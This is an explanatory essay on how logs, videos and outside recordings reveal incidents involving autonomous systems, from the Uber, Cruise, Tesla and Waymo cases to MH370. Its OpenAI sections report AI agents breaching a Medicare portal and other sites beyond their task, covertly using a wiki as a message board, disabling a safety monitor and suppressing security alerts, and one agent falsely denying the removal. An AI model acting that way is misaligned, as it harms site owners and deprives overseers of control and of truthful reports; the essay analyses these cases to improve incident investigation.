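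On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The modified Volvo was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to step in if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent American agency that looks for the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, reported its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

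Uber was still developing the software, and the car's eleven outward cameras recorded continuously instead of waiting for a trigger. Uber gave the investigators data from all 39 minutes the car spent on public roads that evening, including video from a camera facing the operator. At their request, it also supplied a playback of the sensor data. The car was designed to treat a data recording problem as a fault that could make the software immediately hand control back to the operator.

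The NTSB used these data to work out how the software had classified Herzberg and the path it had predicted for her. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h when its radar first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
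| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of that kind of object. The usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, is to continue along the lane. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Although Herzberg had been moving steadily towards the car's lane, the software treated her as a new, stationary object after most of these changes.

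The software also predicted Herzberg's path wrongly at the table's 3.9- and 2.5-second entries, even though its classification had held long enough for it to use some of her earlier positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would follow that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had, it still would not have assigned her a goal, because it assigned none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their observed speed.

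The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. Uber said it added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms and needless violent manoeuvres. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

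The recorded speeds can be used to estimate when the car could still have stopped in time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, so a correct prediction then would have been just early enough. By 1.2 seconds, it was only about 22 metres away. The classifications in the middle of the table therefore mattered more than the last second, although they triggered no emergency response in the car.

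Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, since each part of the software did what its programmers had specified. A recorder triggered by faults would therefore have saved nothing before the crash. Uber required operators to report unusual events on a tablet, but the video shows this operator looking down towards a phone for much of the approach.

Uber had obviously anticipated collisions, but it hadn't listed an object that repeatedly loses its history while crossing the road, so that was an unanticipated event in the terms used here. A record of it survived because the car routinely stored classifications and predictions, whether or not anyone thought they indicated a problem. After the crash, it is easy to write a trigger for it, such as "save the data if an object changes class three times in two seconds".

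The investigators also needed to know how the software worked. They could explain the odd column of "standing still" predictions only because they knew the rule about discarding earlier positions. The published timeline doesn't show why the classifications changed. Someone trying to improve the classifier would need to know whether the bicycle, the darkness or something else caused the changes.

Much of the NTSB's conclusion concerns matters that a car cannot log. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, and that contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

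Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Replaying the recorded data could test that claim up to the moment the new version braked.

### Cruise: a wrong label and a partial video

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her as well, and then made her injuries worse. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes its second-by-second account of the crash, and Fortune (2024) adds what the software did after the impact:

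1. The taxi's sensors detected the other car hitting the woman in the adjacent lane, one car length ahead.
2. The taxi slowed very slightly, a fraction of a second before it hit her itself. Exponent concluded that it could not have predicted the accident.
3. It stopped, but the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.
4. The software then began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 6 metres.

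Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side impact because it clears the lane. The designers had evidently anticipated collisions and programmed the car to move after some of them, but they do not seem to have given it a reliable way to detect a person underneath. Like the delivery robot with no sensor in its side panel, the taxi had a category for contact but did not match the actual contact to it correctly.

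A log of only the software's conclusions would have been misleading. It would have listed a side impact followed by a routine manoeuvre, and an analyst checking hundreds of minor collisions might have had no reason to look further. The raw recordings contradicted that description. According to Electrek (2024), Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. The decisive events were on record almost from the start, and the later controversy was mostly about who had seen the recordings.

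Cruise controlled the video and showed it to officials, including NHTSA and the San Francisco mayor's office, the day after the accident. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to review its dealings with regulators, found that Cruise had played the video, or tried to, in several meetings. Transmission problems kept some officials from seeing the taxi move again, and Cruise's staff did not mention the movement. The firm also found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, as ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports.

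California's Department of Motor Vehicles took a harsher view and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October. According to Cruise's summary, the department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the second movement and the dragging in a meeting the morning after the accident. Cruise said in its defence that it had tried to show the officials everything. Even if it did, an official who watched a video that froze or ended early could not have known that anything was missing.

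When a video is played over a call, the people on the call have to rely on their memory of it. Cruise could easily have prevented this by sending every agency the complete file with its length and digital fingerprint. Each agency could then have checked that it had all 45 seconds, and nobody would have had to reconstruct the meetings afterwards.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the agencies that opened inquiries.

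Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the two reports that Cruise paid for. The published technical report contains redactions. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors' own. In its favour, the report contains much that embarrassed Cruise. A judge at the California utilities regulator had directed Cruise to attach a copy to a settlement motion (Cruise, 2024), so the company could not have kept it entirely private.

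### Benavides v. Tesla: a dispute about whether the data existed

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot. This driver-assistance system steers and controls the speed, but the driver remains responsible. The car approached a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing light. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), McGee was reaching for a phone he had dropped and did not notice Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo standing near their parked car. The crash killed Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Angulo.

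Electrek (2025), which draws on the trial transcript and is strongly critical of Tesla, reports that within about three minutes of the crash the car had combined its sensor video, messages from its internal network and EDR data into a single file. The file's name contained the words "collision" and "airbag-deployment", so Tesla's engineers had listed this kind of event and arranged to record it. The car sent the file to Tesla's server and then deleted its own copy.

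Uploading data quickly protects it, because a fire, a dead battery or a careless salvage yard can destroy whatever is still in the car. But once the car had deleted its copy, Tesla held the only intact one, and everyone else had to rely on the company to say whether it existed.

Police tried repeatedly to obtain the data. Electrek describes what followed as years of "deception and misdirection" by Tesla, and the plaintiffs eventually turned to the car itself. Alan Moore, a mechanical engineer who specialises in reconstructing accidents, worked for them on recovering data from the Autopilot computer, with help from a hacker known as greentheonly. The press accounts, including TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent*, describe a recovery in several steps:

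1. The plaintiffs obtained the original hardware from the Florida Highway Patrol.
2. The hacker warned them not to simply switch it on, because doing so could destroy evidence.
3. They made a forensic copy of the computer's contents, so that the hacker could search without changing the original.
4. In the copy, the hacker found the collision data within minutes. The computer had marked them for deletion but had not erased them.
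5. The data showed that Tesla had received the file almost immediately after the crash. The hacker later used them to make a video of what the car had detected.

The recovery was possible because computers usually delete files by marking their space as free, which leaves the contents in place until new data overwrites them. Once switched on, a computer starts writing new data and may overwrite the deleted files, much as a ring buffer overwrites its oldest entries. The data survived for years partly because the computer was switched off during that time.

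Tesla gave a different account. According to The Spokesman-Review, the company later said in court that it had had the data on its own servers all along, and it said it had produced similar data in other lawsuits. If so, the data were never permanently lost, but that does not explain why police and plaintiffs had such trouble getting the file. A company that has the data may fail to find them or may withhold them, and the presence of a log on its server does not show which happened.

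Koopman, who said he had no direct knowledge of the case, said at a panel covered in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a Tesla generally "phones home" after a crash with some of its operating data, including whether Autopilot was on. An engineer who knows this has reason to request the transmitted data and look for traces of the transmission in the car.

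The recovered data showed that the car had detected the people in front of it. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* describes the hacker's annotated video as showing a planned path straight through the couple's vehicle. The video's labels and lines are one expert's interpretation of the data. The data could not show that McGee was reaching for a phone; that detail came from McGee.

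In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami returned a verdict of about $243 million against Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes the main claims as two design defects. Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and it had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. The plaintiffs could have argued both without the recovered file. In discussing the punitive damages, the same account mentions the suggestions that data had been deleted. The handling of the log may therefore have cost Tesla more than its contents did, but the verdict does not show how much weight the jury gave each piece of evidence. Later in 2025 Tesla asked the court to throw the verdict out.

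A digital fingerprint would have helped here too. If the car had sent one for its crash file to the police or an independent trustee, the plaintiffs would have known from the first week that the file existed and could have checked any copy Tesla gave them. Nobody could have learned the file's contents from the fingerprint.

### OpenAI's agents: finding the incident in the log

An AI agent's text records are small enough to keep for months, so its operator can discover an incident long after it happened, as in the breach of a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

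An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

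| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

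The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies heard about it nine days after the email. Part of this last delay was ordinary bureaucracy, because OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public. The longer delays came earlier, when only OpenAI had the records.

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No public account mentions an alarm in June, and the record existed for almost eight weeks before anyone is known to have recognised what it contained. Storing everything avoided the problem of choosing what to record, but it made the record harder to search. If a search program wrongly flags one harmless run in a million, it produces 1,000 false alarms per billion runs for people to read. A stricter search produces fewer false alarms but is more likely to miss a breach that looks like ordinary research.

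Reviewers can also search logs for events that the designers did not anticipate. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without being instructed to, and OpenAI later found several similar incidents. Once it knew of one case, it could look for others in runs that had already finished. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reports that the review was still going on in late September, when OpenAI disclosed that agents had also interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways.

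In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company said it had found "no evidence" that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The absence of patient records from the log is strong evidence that the agent did not access them if OpenAI stored every command the agent sent and every reply it received, but much weaker evidence if the log omitted or shortened some of the replies. OpenAI offered to provide supporting evidence, which outsiders have not seen.

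The Australian government reviewed the incident but has not published the full report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report such incidents quickly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had recommended that developers keep certain records of their agents and give those records to investigators on request.

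### An agent's account of itself

An AI agent can give a false answer when asked what it did. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that, while working on a routine programming task, removed a safety monitor from the program and then told the user that it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers this case and another in which an agent suppressed security alerts.

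The records showed that the monitor was gone and that the agent had denied removing it. According to OpenAI, they also showed that in both cases the agent had first considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. Although the records were enough to prove the denial false, the company had no "satisfying explanation" of the behaviour. It suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agent pursued its task too doggedly.

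Witnesses in the exoskeleton accident also contradicted one another, but investigators still interviewed them. An agent's account of its own actions has additional weaknesses. The same model that took the action answers the questions, so a misunderstanding that led to the action can also distort the answer. During a long task, the agent may no longer have access to earlier steps but can still produce a fluent answer about them. It may also report what it had planned to do rather than what it did.

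Suppose a user asks an agent whether it changed a company's billing settings, and the agent says no. A separate program that records every file change has an entry for the billing settings at 14:07. The user can rely on that entry because the agent did not write it and cannot edit it. If the agent kept its own log of changes, the log and the denial might both be wrong in the same way.

The agent's answers are still worth storing. Software can often detect a mismatch between an agent's report and the separate record, so a mismatch could serve as a trigger. This trigger would catch a false denial of any action that the separate record covers.

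### How the cases compare

| Case | Decisive event | Anticipated? | Who held the record | How it reached outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Software repeatedly discards a pedestrian's history | No | Uber | Uber gave it to the NTSB |
| Cruise | Taxi moves with a person underneath | A collision was; a person trapped underneath apparently was not | Cruise | Partial viewings, then commissioned reports |
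| Benavides | Crash that deploys an airbag | Yes | Tesla | Plaintiffs recovered it from the car |
| Medicare | Agent breaks into an outside website | No public sign of an alarm at the time | OpenAI | OpenAI's email, 83 days later |
| False denial | Agent removes a monitor and denies it | Unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI's published report |

A recording of the decisive event existed in all five cases. In these cases, at least, access to the records caused more trouble than gaps in them. The Benavides crash was the kind of event its logging trigger was designed to capture, yet it led to the longest fight over the data. The Tempe fault was not on any list of anticipated events, but the NTSB had a detailed timeline of it within two years.

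The NTSB had an advantage over the others because it was an outside body with technical staff, received the data for the entire trip, and could ask for more when it needed a playback. The plaintiffs in Florida had to find out what to ask for, the officials in California did not know they had seen only part of a video, and Services Australia did not know there was anything to ask about.

Broad recording also mattered because Uber's continuous data, Cruise's video and OpenAI's stored runs all preserved events that a list of triggers might have missed. None of the three is typical of autonomous systems. A research car carries more storage than a delivery robot, a robotaxi company has strong reasons to keep video of a serious collision, and text takes up little space.

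### Which cases become known

These cases don't show that logs usually contain the answer. People investigate at length when somebody dies, a regulator intervenes or a newspaper takes an interest, and the investigation makes a good case study only if there is something to analyse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 incidents leave a useful log, and that 20 of those 100 lead to detailed public reports. All 20 reports will describe a useful log although 90% of the incidents left none, and they would look the same if only 10% had left none.

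Near misses are almost absent for similar reasons. If Herzberg had walked a little faster, the car might have passed behind her and stored the same inconsistent classifications. Nobody outside Uber would have read them, and possibly nobody inside. The software had presumably discarded the histories of other objects on earlier drives, but the NTSB's timeline covers only the fatal drive.

Companies also influence which cases the public hears about. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out the company's own voluntary rules for disclosing unexpected behaviour, alongside six reports from the previous six months. That is more than most companies publish, but outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents the rules excluded. Earlier that month, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stayed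 quiet for weeks about agents that used the site as a message board.

News coverage can distort even a published investigation. Luu, who wrote detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, read five news stories about it and suspected that the writers of four had not read the report. Brief summaries of such cases tend to identify who was to blame but omit the sequence of events, which someone designing a recorder needs.

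## Events found through recordings made by others

If an event harms nobody, a company can keep a record of it for months without anyone outside finding out. Sometimes someone else's camera reveals it. Between 2025 and 2026, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly revealed such events involving Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet.

### From a phone in Atlanta to the buses in Austin

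American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it near children who were getting off. A phone video of the manoeuvre spread online, and the local station WXIA-TV aired footage of it, according to Michigan Public (2025).

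The road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only the incident in the media report. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and after talking to the company, the agency thought it highly likely that there had been other incidents.

The Austin school district already had recordings of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses. The buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and the Atlanta incident prompted the district to review the footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said that bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. The videos showed that the cars had been passing buses since the first week of classes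 in August.

The district had already been mailing tickets for these violations. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that it had sent vehicle owners more than 6,700 school bus citations in total since August. A handful of tickets to one company would be easy to overlook among that many. As with OpenAI's review of its agents' past runs, people found the pattern after they learned from one known case what to search for.

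The district's count then grew as follows, according to NewsNation, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), and The Texas Tribune (2026).

| Date | What happened | Austin's count |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | The district writes to Waymo | 12 |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a software fix | |
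| 20 November | The district asks Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours; Waymo later declines | 19 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles | |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens an investigation | 23 or 24 |
| 9 March | The Texas Tribune reports the number of tickets so far | 25 |

### A fix that did not end the violations

Waymo explained the fault in the recall report it filed with the agency, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

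1. The cars had a feature to stop them from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses.
2. A software release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how they predicted what other road users would do.
3. A car waiting for a school bus could now conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove on to clear the way, although the stop arm was still out.

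Waymo had obviously anticipated school buses, but apparently not that an attempt to better predict what a bus would do would make a courtesy feature override the duty to stop.

On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a correction before its next regular release, and it updated the cars gradually between 5 and 17 November. In its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five violations occurred after Waymo's 5 November assurance that updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

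According to NewsNation, however, the latest of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished updating its fleet. The videos cannot show whether those five cars already had the new software, but Waymo's records of each car's software version could show whether the fix had failed or had not yet been installed.

Later violations need another explanation. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Ekbatani said two or three more violations followed. On 19 December a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

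Other violations happened before 22 September, the date of the first event that Waymo attributes to the fault. The Atlanta schools' count of nine starts in May 2025, and Austin's recordings begin in August. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, which leaves out at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations. Some of these may have had a different cause, even if they look the same on video.

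In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But in Austin's figures, 19 of the 25 violations ticketed by early March came before that date, so NHTSA must be counting a different set of incidents.

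Part of that set may come from Waymo itself. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency's filing lists eight Austin citations and marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. In its inquiry, NHTSA has not found that the fix failed.

### The pass of 12 January

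One incident is public in enough detail to compare what the bus and the company each recorded. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account:

1. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.
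3. The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

Video showed the movements of all six vehicles that passed the bus. It could not have captured the question and answer sent between the car and an office in another state, so those details must have come from Waymo, a party to the investigation. On video alone, the incident looks like the fault in the recall report, in which a car stops and then leaves too soon, but the question and answer suggest a different cause and remedy.

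Waymo's records alone could also have misled an analyst. If the log stored the assistant's answer as a fact about the scene, a later search for cars that had passed "a bus with active signals" would have missed this car. The "side impact" label in the Cruise case could have misled an analyst in the same way.

Nobody has published why the assistant answered "No". The image might have been poor, or the assistant might have looked at the wrong vehicle or simply made a mistake. An investigator would want to see what was on the assistant's screen, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for video of any remote assistance in these incidents.

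The NTSB has since added a 25 March violation to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. The board has published only preliminary information and no probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates its findings.

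### Whether Waymo's own monitoring noticed

Waymo's recall report states that the company identified the first known event, on 22 September, "through field monitoring" and that the event led to no citation. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but the report doesn't name a city. It describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded, while NHTSA describes the Atlanta car as stopping first, so these may be separate events.

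The report doesn't define field monitoring either. The term could cover software that searches the cars' logs, or employees who watch the news. Waymo worked out only later that this event was the first of its kind, and the report gives no date for that finding.

The evidence is better for October, when Waymo's engineers analysed "increased rates" of cars passing extended stop arms. They must have been counting these events to see an increase, though the count could have come from logs, tickets or both. Pickford argues that the company knew about the violations because it paid every ticket on time. But in its letter of 29 October the district asked for $2,100 in outstanding fines, and a payment by an accounts department wouldn't prove that an engineer had seen the ticket.

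In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident. The answers were due on 20 January 2026 and do not appear to be public, so it is unknown whether Waymo's monitoring flagged any particular Austin violation before the district did. In a separate investigation, into a car that struck a child in Santa Monica, the public copy of Waymo's reply appears to leave the answer about complaints and field reports blank.

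With those answers, an analyst could also estimate how many violations both sides missed. Suppose the bus cameras recorded 20 violations, Waymo's monitoring flagged 30 in the same places and period, and 15 appear on both lists. The monitoring then caught 75% of the violations the cameras recorded. If it also caught 75% of all violations, there were 40 in total. The two lists together contain 35, so both sides missed about five. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a violation more likely to be on the other. If blatant violations are easier for both to catch, the true total is higher.

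### Emergency scenes and crash counts

None of the Austin violations involved a collision, so neither a recorder triggered by crashes nor a regulator who counted only crashes would have registered any of them.

In 2023, San Francisco's fire department reported that driverless cars had obstructed its work at emergencies. A car that blocks a fire engine without touching it has not crashed, so a fire department can accumulate many such reports without any change in the crash statistics.

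Austin has far more recorded issues with self-driving cars than recorded crashes. The Texas Tribune found that the city had documented 230 issues since 2023, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers. For 2024, the city recorded two crashes involving a self-driving car, and the newspaper counted fewer than two dozen in Austin in the data that companies must report under a federal order. The periods differ, and not all of the 230 issues were dangerous, but most of them were evidently not crashes.

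A bystander's video from 1 March 2026 shows a Waymo car blocking the street in front of an ambulance after a gunman shot and killed three people. The ambulance driver had to find another route, and a police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving. Emergency officials said the delay did not significantly affect their response, which the video alone could not have established. They would need the car's log to learn why it stopped there.

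### Matching a video with a log

To match a recording to a log, an investigator has to identify the vehicle, where it was, and the time on its own clock. NHTSA asked Waymo for the corresponding details of each incident, including the vehicle's 17-character identification number, GPS coordinates and local time. It also asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, with a synchronised rendering of the software's planned and predicted paths.

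Identifying the car in a recording can be the hardest part, because a fleet may contain thousands that look alike. A legible licence plate solves the problem. If a phone video shows no plate, the company can search its logs for every car within, say, 50 metres of the spot in the few minutes around the recording. If two cars qualify, their direction of travel may distinguish them. Buildings can cause GPS errors of several metres, so a landmark in the picture is often a better guide to which lane a car was in.

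Mismatched clocks cause subtler errors. The bus stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. local time, but a log that uses universal time would put the stop at 13:55. The clocks in cheap cameras also drift, and may not have been set since the cameras were installed.

Suppose a shop's security camera filmed the delivery robot brushing the bicycle, and also filmed the robot stopping once before the contact and once after. The robot's log contains both stops because its wheel speed fell to zero.

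| Event | Shop camera's clock | Robot's clock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stop | 17:31:10 | 17:29:23 | 107 seconds |
| Contact with the bicycle | 17:31:52 | ? | |
| Second stop | 17:33:40 | 17:31:53 | 107 seconds |

The camera's clock is 107 seconds ahead both times, so the offset was steady and the contact happened at about 17:30:05 by the robot's clock. The camera displays only whole seconds, which leaves an error of up to a second either way. At ten sets of readings a second, the investigator has only about 20 sets to examine.

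Counting frames can narrow this further. If the camera takes 25 frames a second and there are 1,050 frames between the first stop and the contact, exactly 42 seconds passed, provided the camera dropped no frames. Someone who looked up 17:31:52 in the log without making the correction would find the robot almost 180 metres further on, moving at a walking pace of 6 km/h with ordinary motor readings, and might well conclude that it had touched nobody.

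Once the records are aligned, investigators can use each to check claims based on the other. Waymo said that in the Atlanta incident the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. Images from the car's own cameras could show what was visible from the car, but a video taken from the far side of the bus cannot.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

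Human drivers committed the vast majority of Austin's stop-arm violations, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo's 19 were about 0.3% of the 6,700 citations the district mailed. That percentage doesn't show whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than people at stopping for school buses, because it also depends on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers encountered the buses.

Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped buses almost three times as often as the average vehicle if they made up 0.1% of the vehicles that encountered one, but less than a third as often if they made up 1%. Their actual share is not public. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each of its cars has encountered a stopped school bus, but a fair comparison also needs the number for human drivers on the same roads. If the district's cameras keep complete videos, it could estimate that number by counting the vehicles that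 stop correctly in a sample of them.

Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country and that the company was confident they outperform human drivers. Many of those encounters may involve moving buses. Pickford said that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, while Waymo's cars kept reoffending. This is a reasonable complaint about how slowly the company corrected its software, but it compares one person with a fleet, which has far more opportunities to reoffend.

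Differences in exposure also make it harder to tell whether the fix helped. The district counted 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of school and about five in the next eight, but the second period included school holidays, and Waymo's mileage in Austin may have changed.

### Where there is no camera, or no footage left

Ekbatani reports that Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Few other places are watched so closely. Los Angeles' school district told Blad that it had no documented violations by driverless cars around its buses, and other districts did not reply. Without knowing how many of those buses carry cameras and whether anyone has searched the footage, it is impossible to tell whether a district had no violations or simply did not record them. Even in Austin, the stop-arm cameras are built to catch one offence, so they would reveal little about how the same cars behave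 at a pedestrian crossing.

Most security cameras also use a ring buffer, so footage can disappear before anyone asks for it. If the shop's system keeps two days of video, the footage of the contact is already gone when the cyclist complains on the third day. The cyclist would have had to ask the shop's owner to save it within two days, while dealing with a broken wrist.

Storing the videos for longer would help investigators but reduce the privacy of everyone else recorded in them. Children were visible in six of the bus videos that the Austin television station KXAN reviewed for the report NewsNation carried. An investigator needs the licence plate, the time and the vehicles' movements to match a car with its log, so the district could blur the children's faces in any copy it releases and restrict access to the original.

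## Changing what is logged after deployment

If neither the robot nor a nearby camera recorded an event, engineers can still arrange to record the next one. In the best-known example, they changed what a satellite network logged on the ground, without modifying the aircraft that used it.

### The timing value that helped trace MH370

On 8 March 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Searchers began near its last reported position, in the Gulf of Thailand. But the aircraft's satellite terminal, which handled calls and data, kept exchanging short messages with a ground station in Perth, Australia, for about seven hours after controllers lost contact.

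Most of these messages were routine. If a terminal sent nothing for an hour, the network checked whether it was still connected, and the terminal replied. The replies did not include a position, but the Perth station logged how late each one arrived, a value called the burst timing offset.

Inmarsat, which ran the network, had decided to store this value because of its experience with Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Mark Dickinson, the company's vice president of satellite operations, says in Via Satellite's *Inmarsat Exec Talks About Operator’s Role in Search for MH370* that Inmarsat did not know precisely how the value might be useful but "had a hunch". The software upgrade that stored the value reached Perth in 2013, the year before MH370 disappeared.

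Ashton, Shuster Bruce and colleagues (2014), in *The Search for MH370*, explain how Inmarsat's engineers turned the timing into a distance:

1. A message travels from Perth to the satellite and on to the aircraft, and the reply returns the same way. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the time taken gives the length of the round trip.
2. The logged value also contains a fixed offset from the equipment. The engineers worked this out from 17 messages sent in the half hour before take-off, when they knew where the aircraft was.
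3. They removed the offset, converted the time to a distance and halved it. This gave the one-way path from Perth through the satellite to the aircraft.
4. They knew the positions of Perth and the satellite, so they subtracted the distance between them.

distance from satellite to aircraft = speed of light × (timing value − fixed offset) ÷ 2 − distance from satellite to Perth

Each extra microsecond of delay means the aircraft is about 150 metres further from the satellite. In the messages sent before take-off, the largest error was less than 9 kilometres.

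ATSB's *Update to Signalling Unit Logs December 2014* (2014), from Australia's transport safety investigators, points out that knowing the aircraft's distance from the satellite is not enough to determine its position. All the places at a given distance form a ring on the Earth's surface. The engineers discarded the parts of each ring that the aircraft could not have reached, which left a series of arcs that it must have crossed at known times. To choose between a northern and a southern route, they used small shifts in the signal's frequency caused by the movement of the aircraft and the satellite. The southern route fitted much better, although a single frequency reading left the aircraft's heading uncertain by 28 degrees either way.

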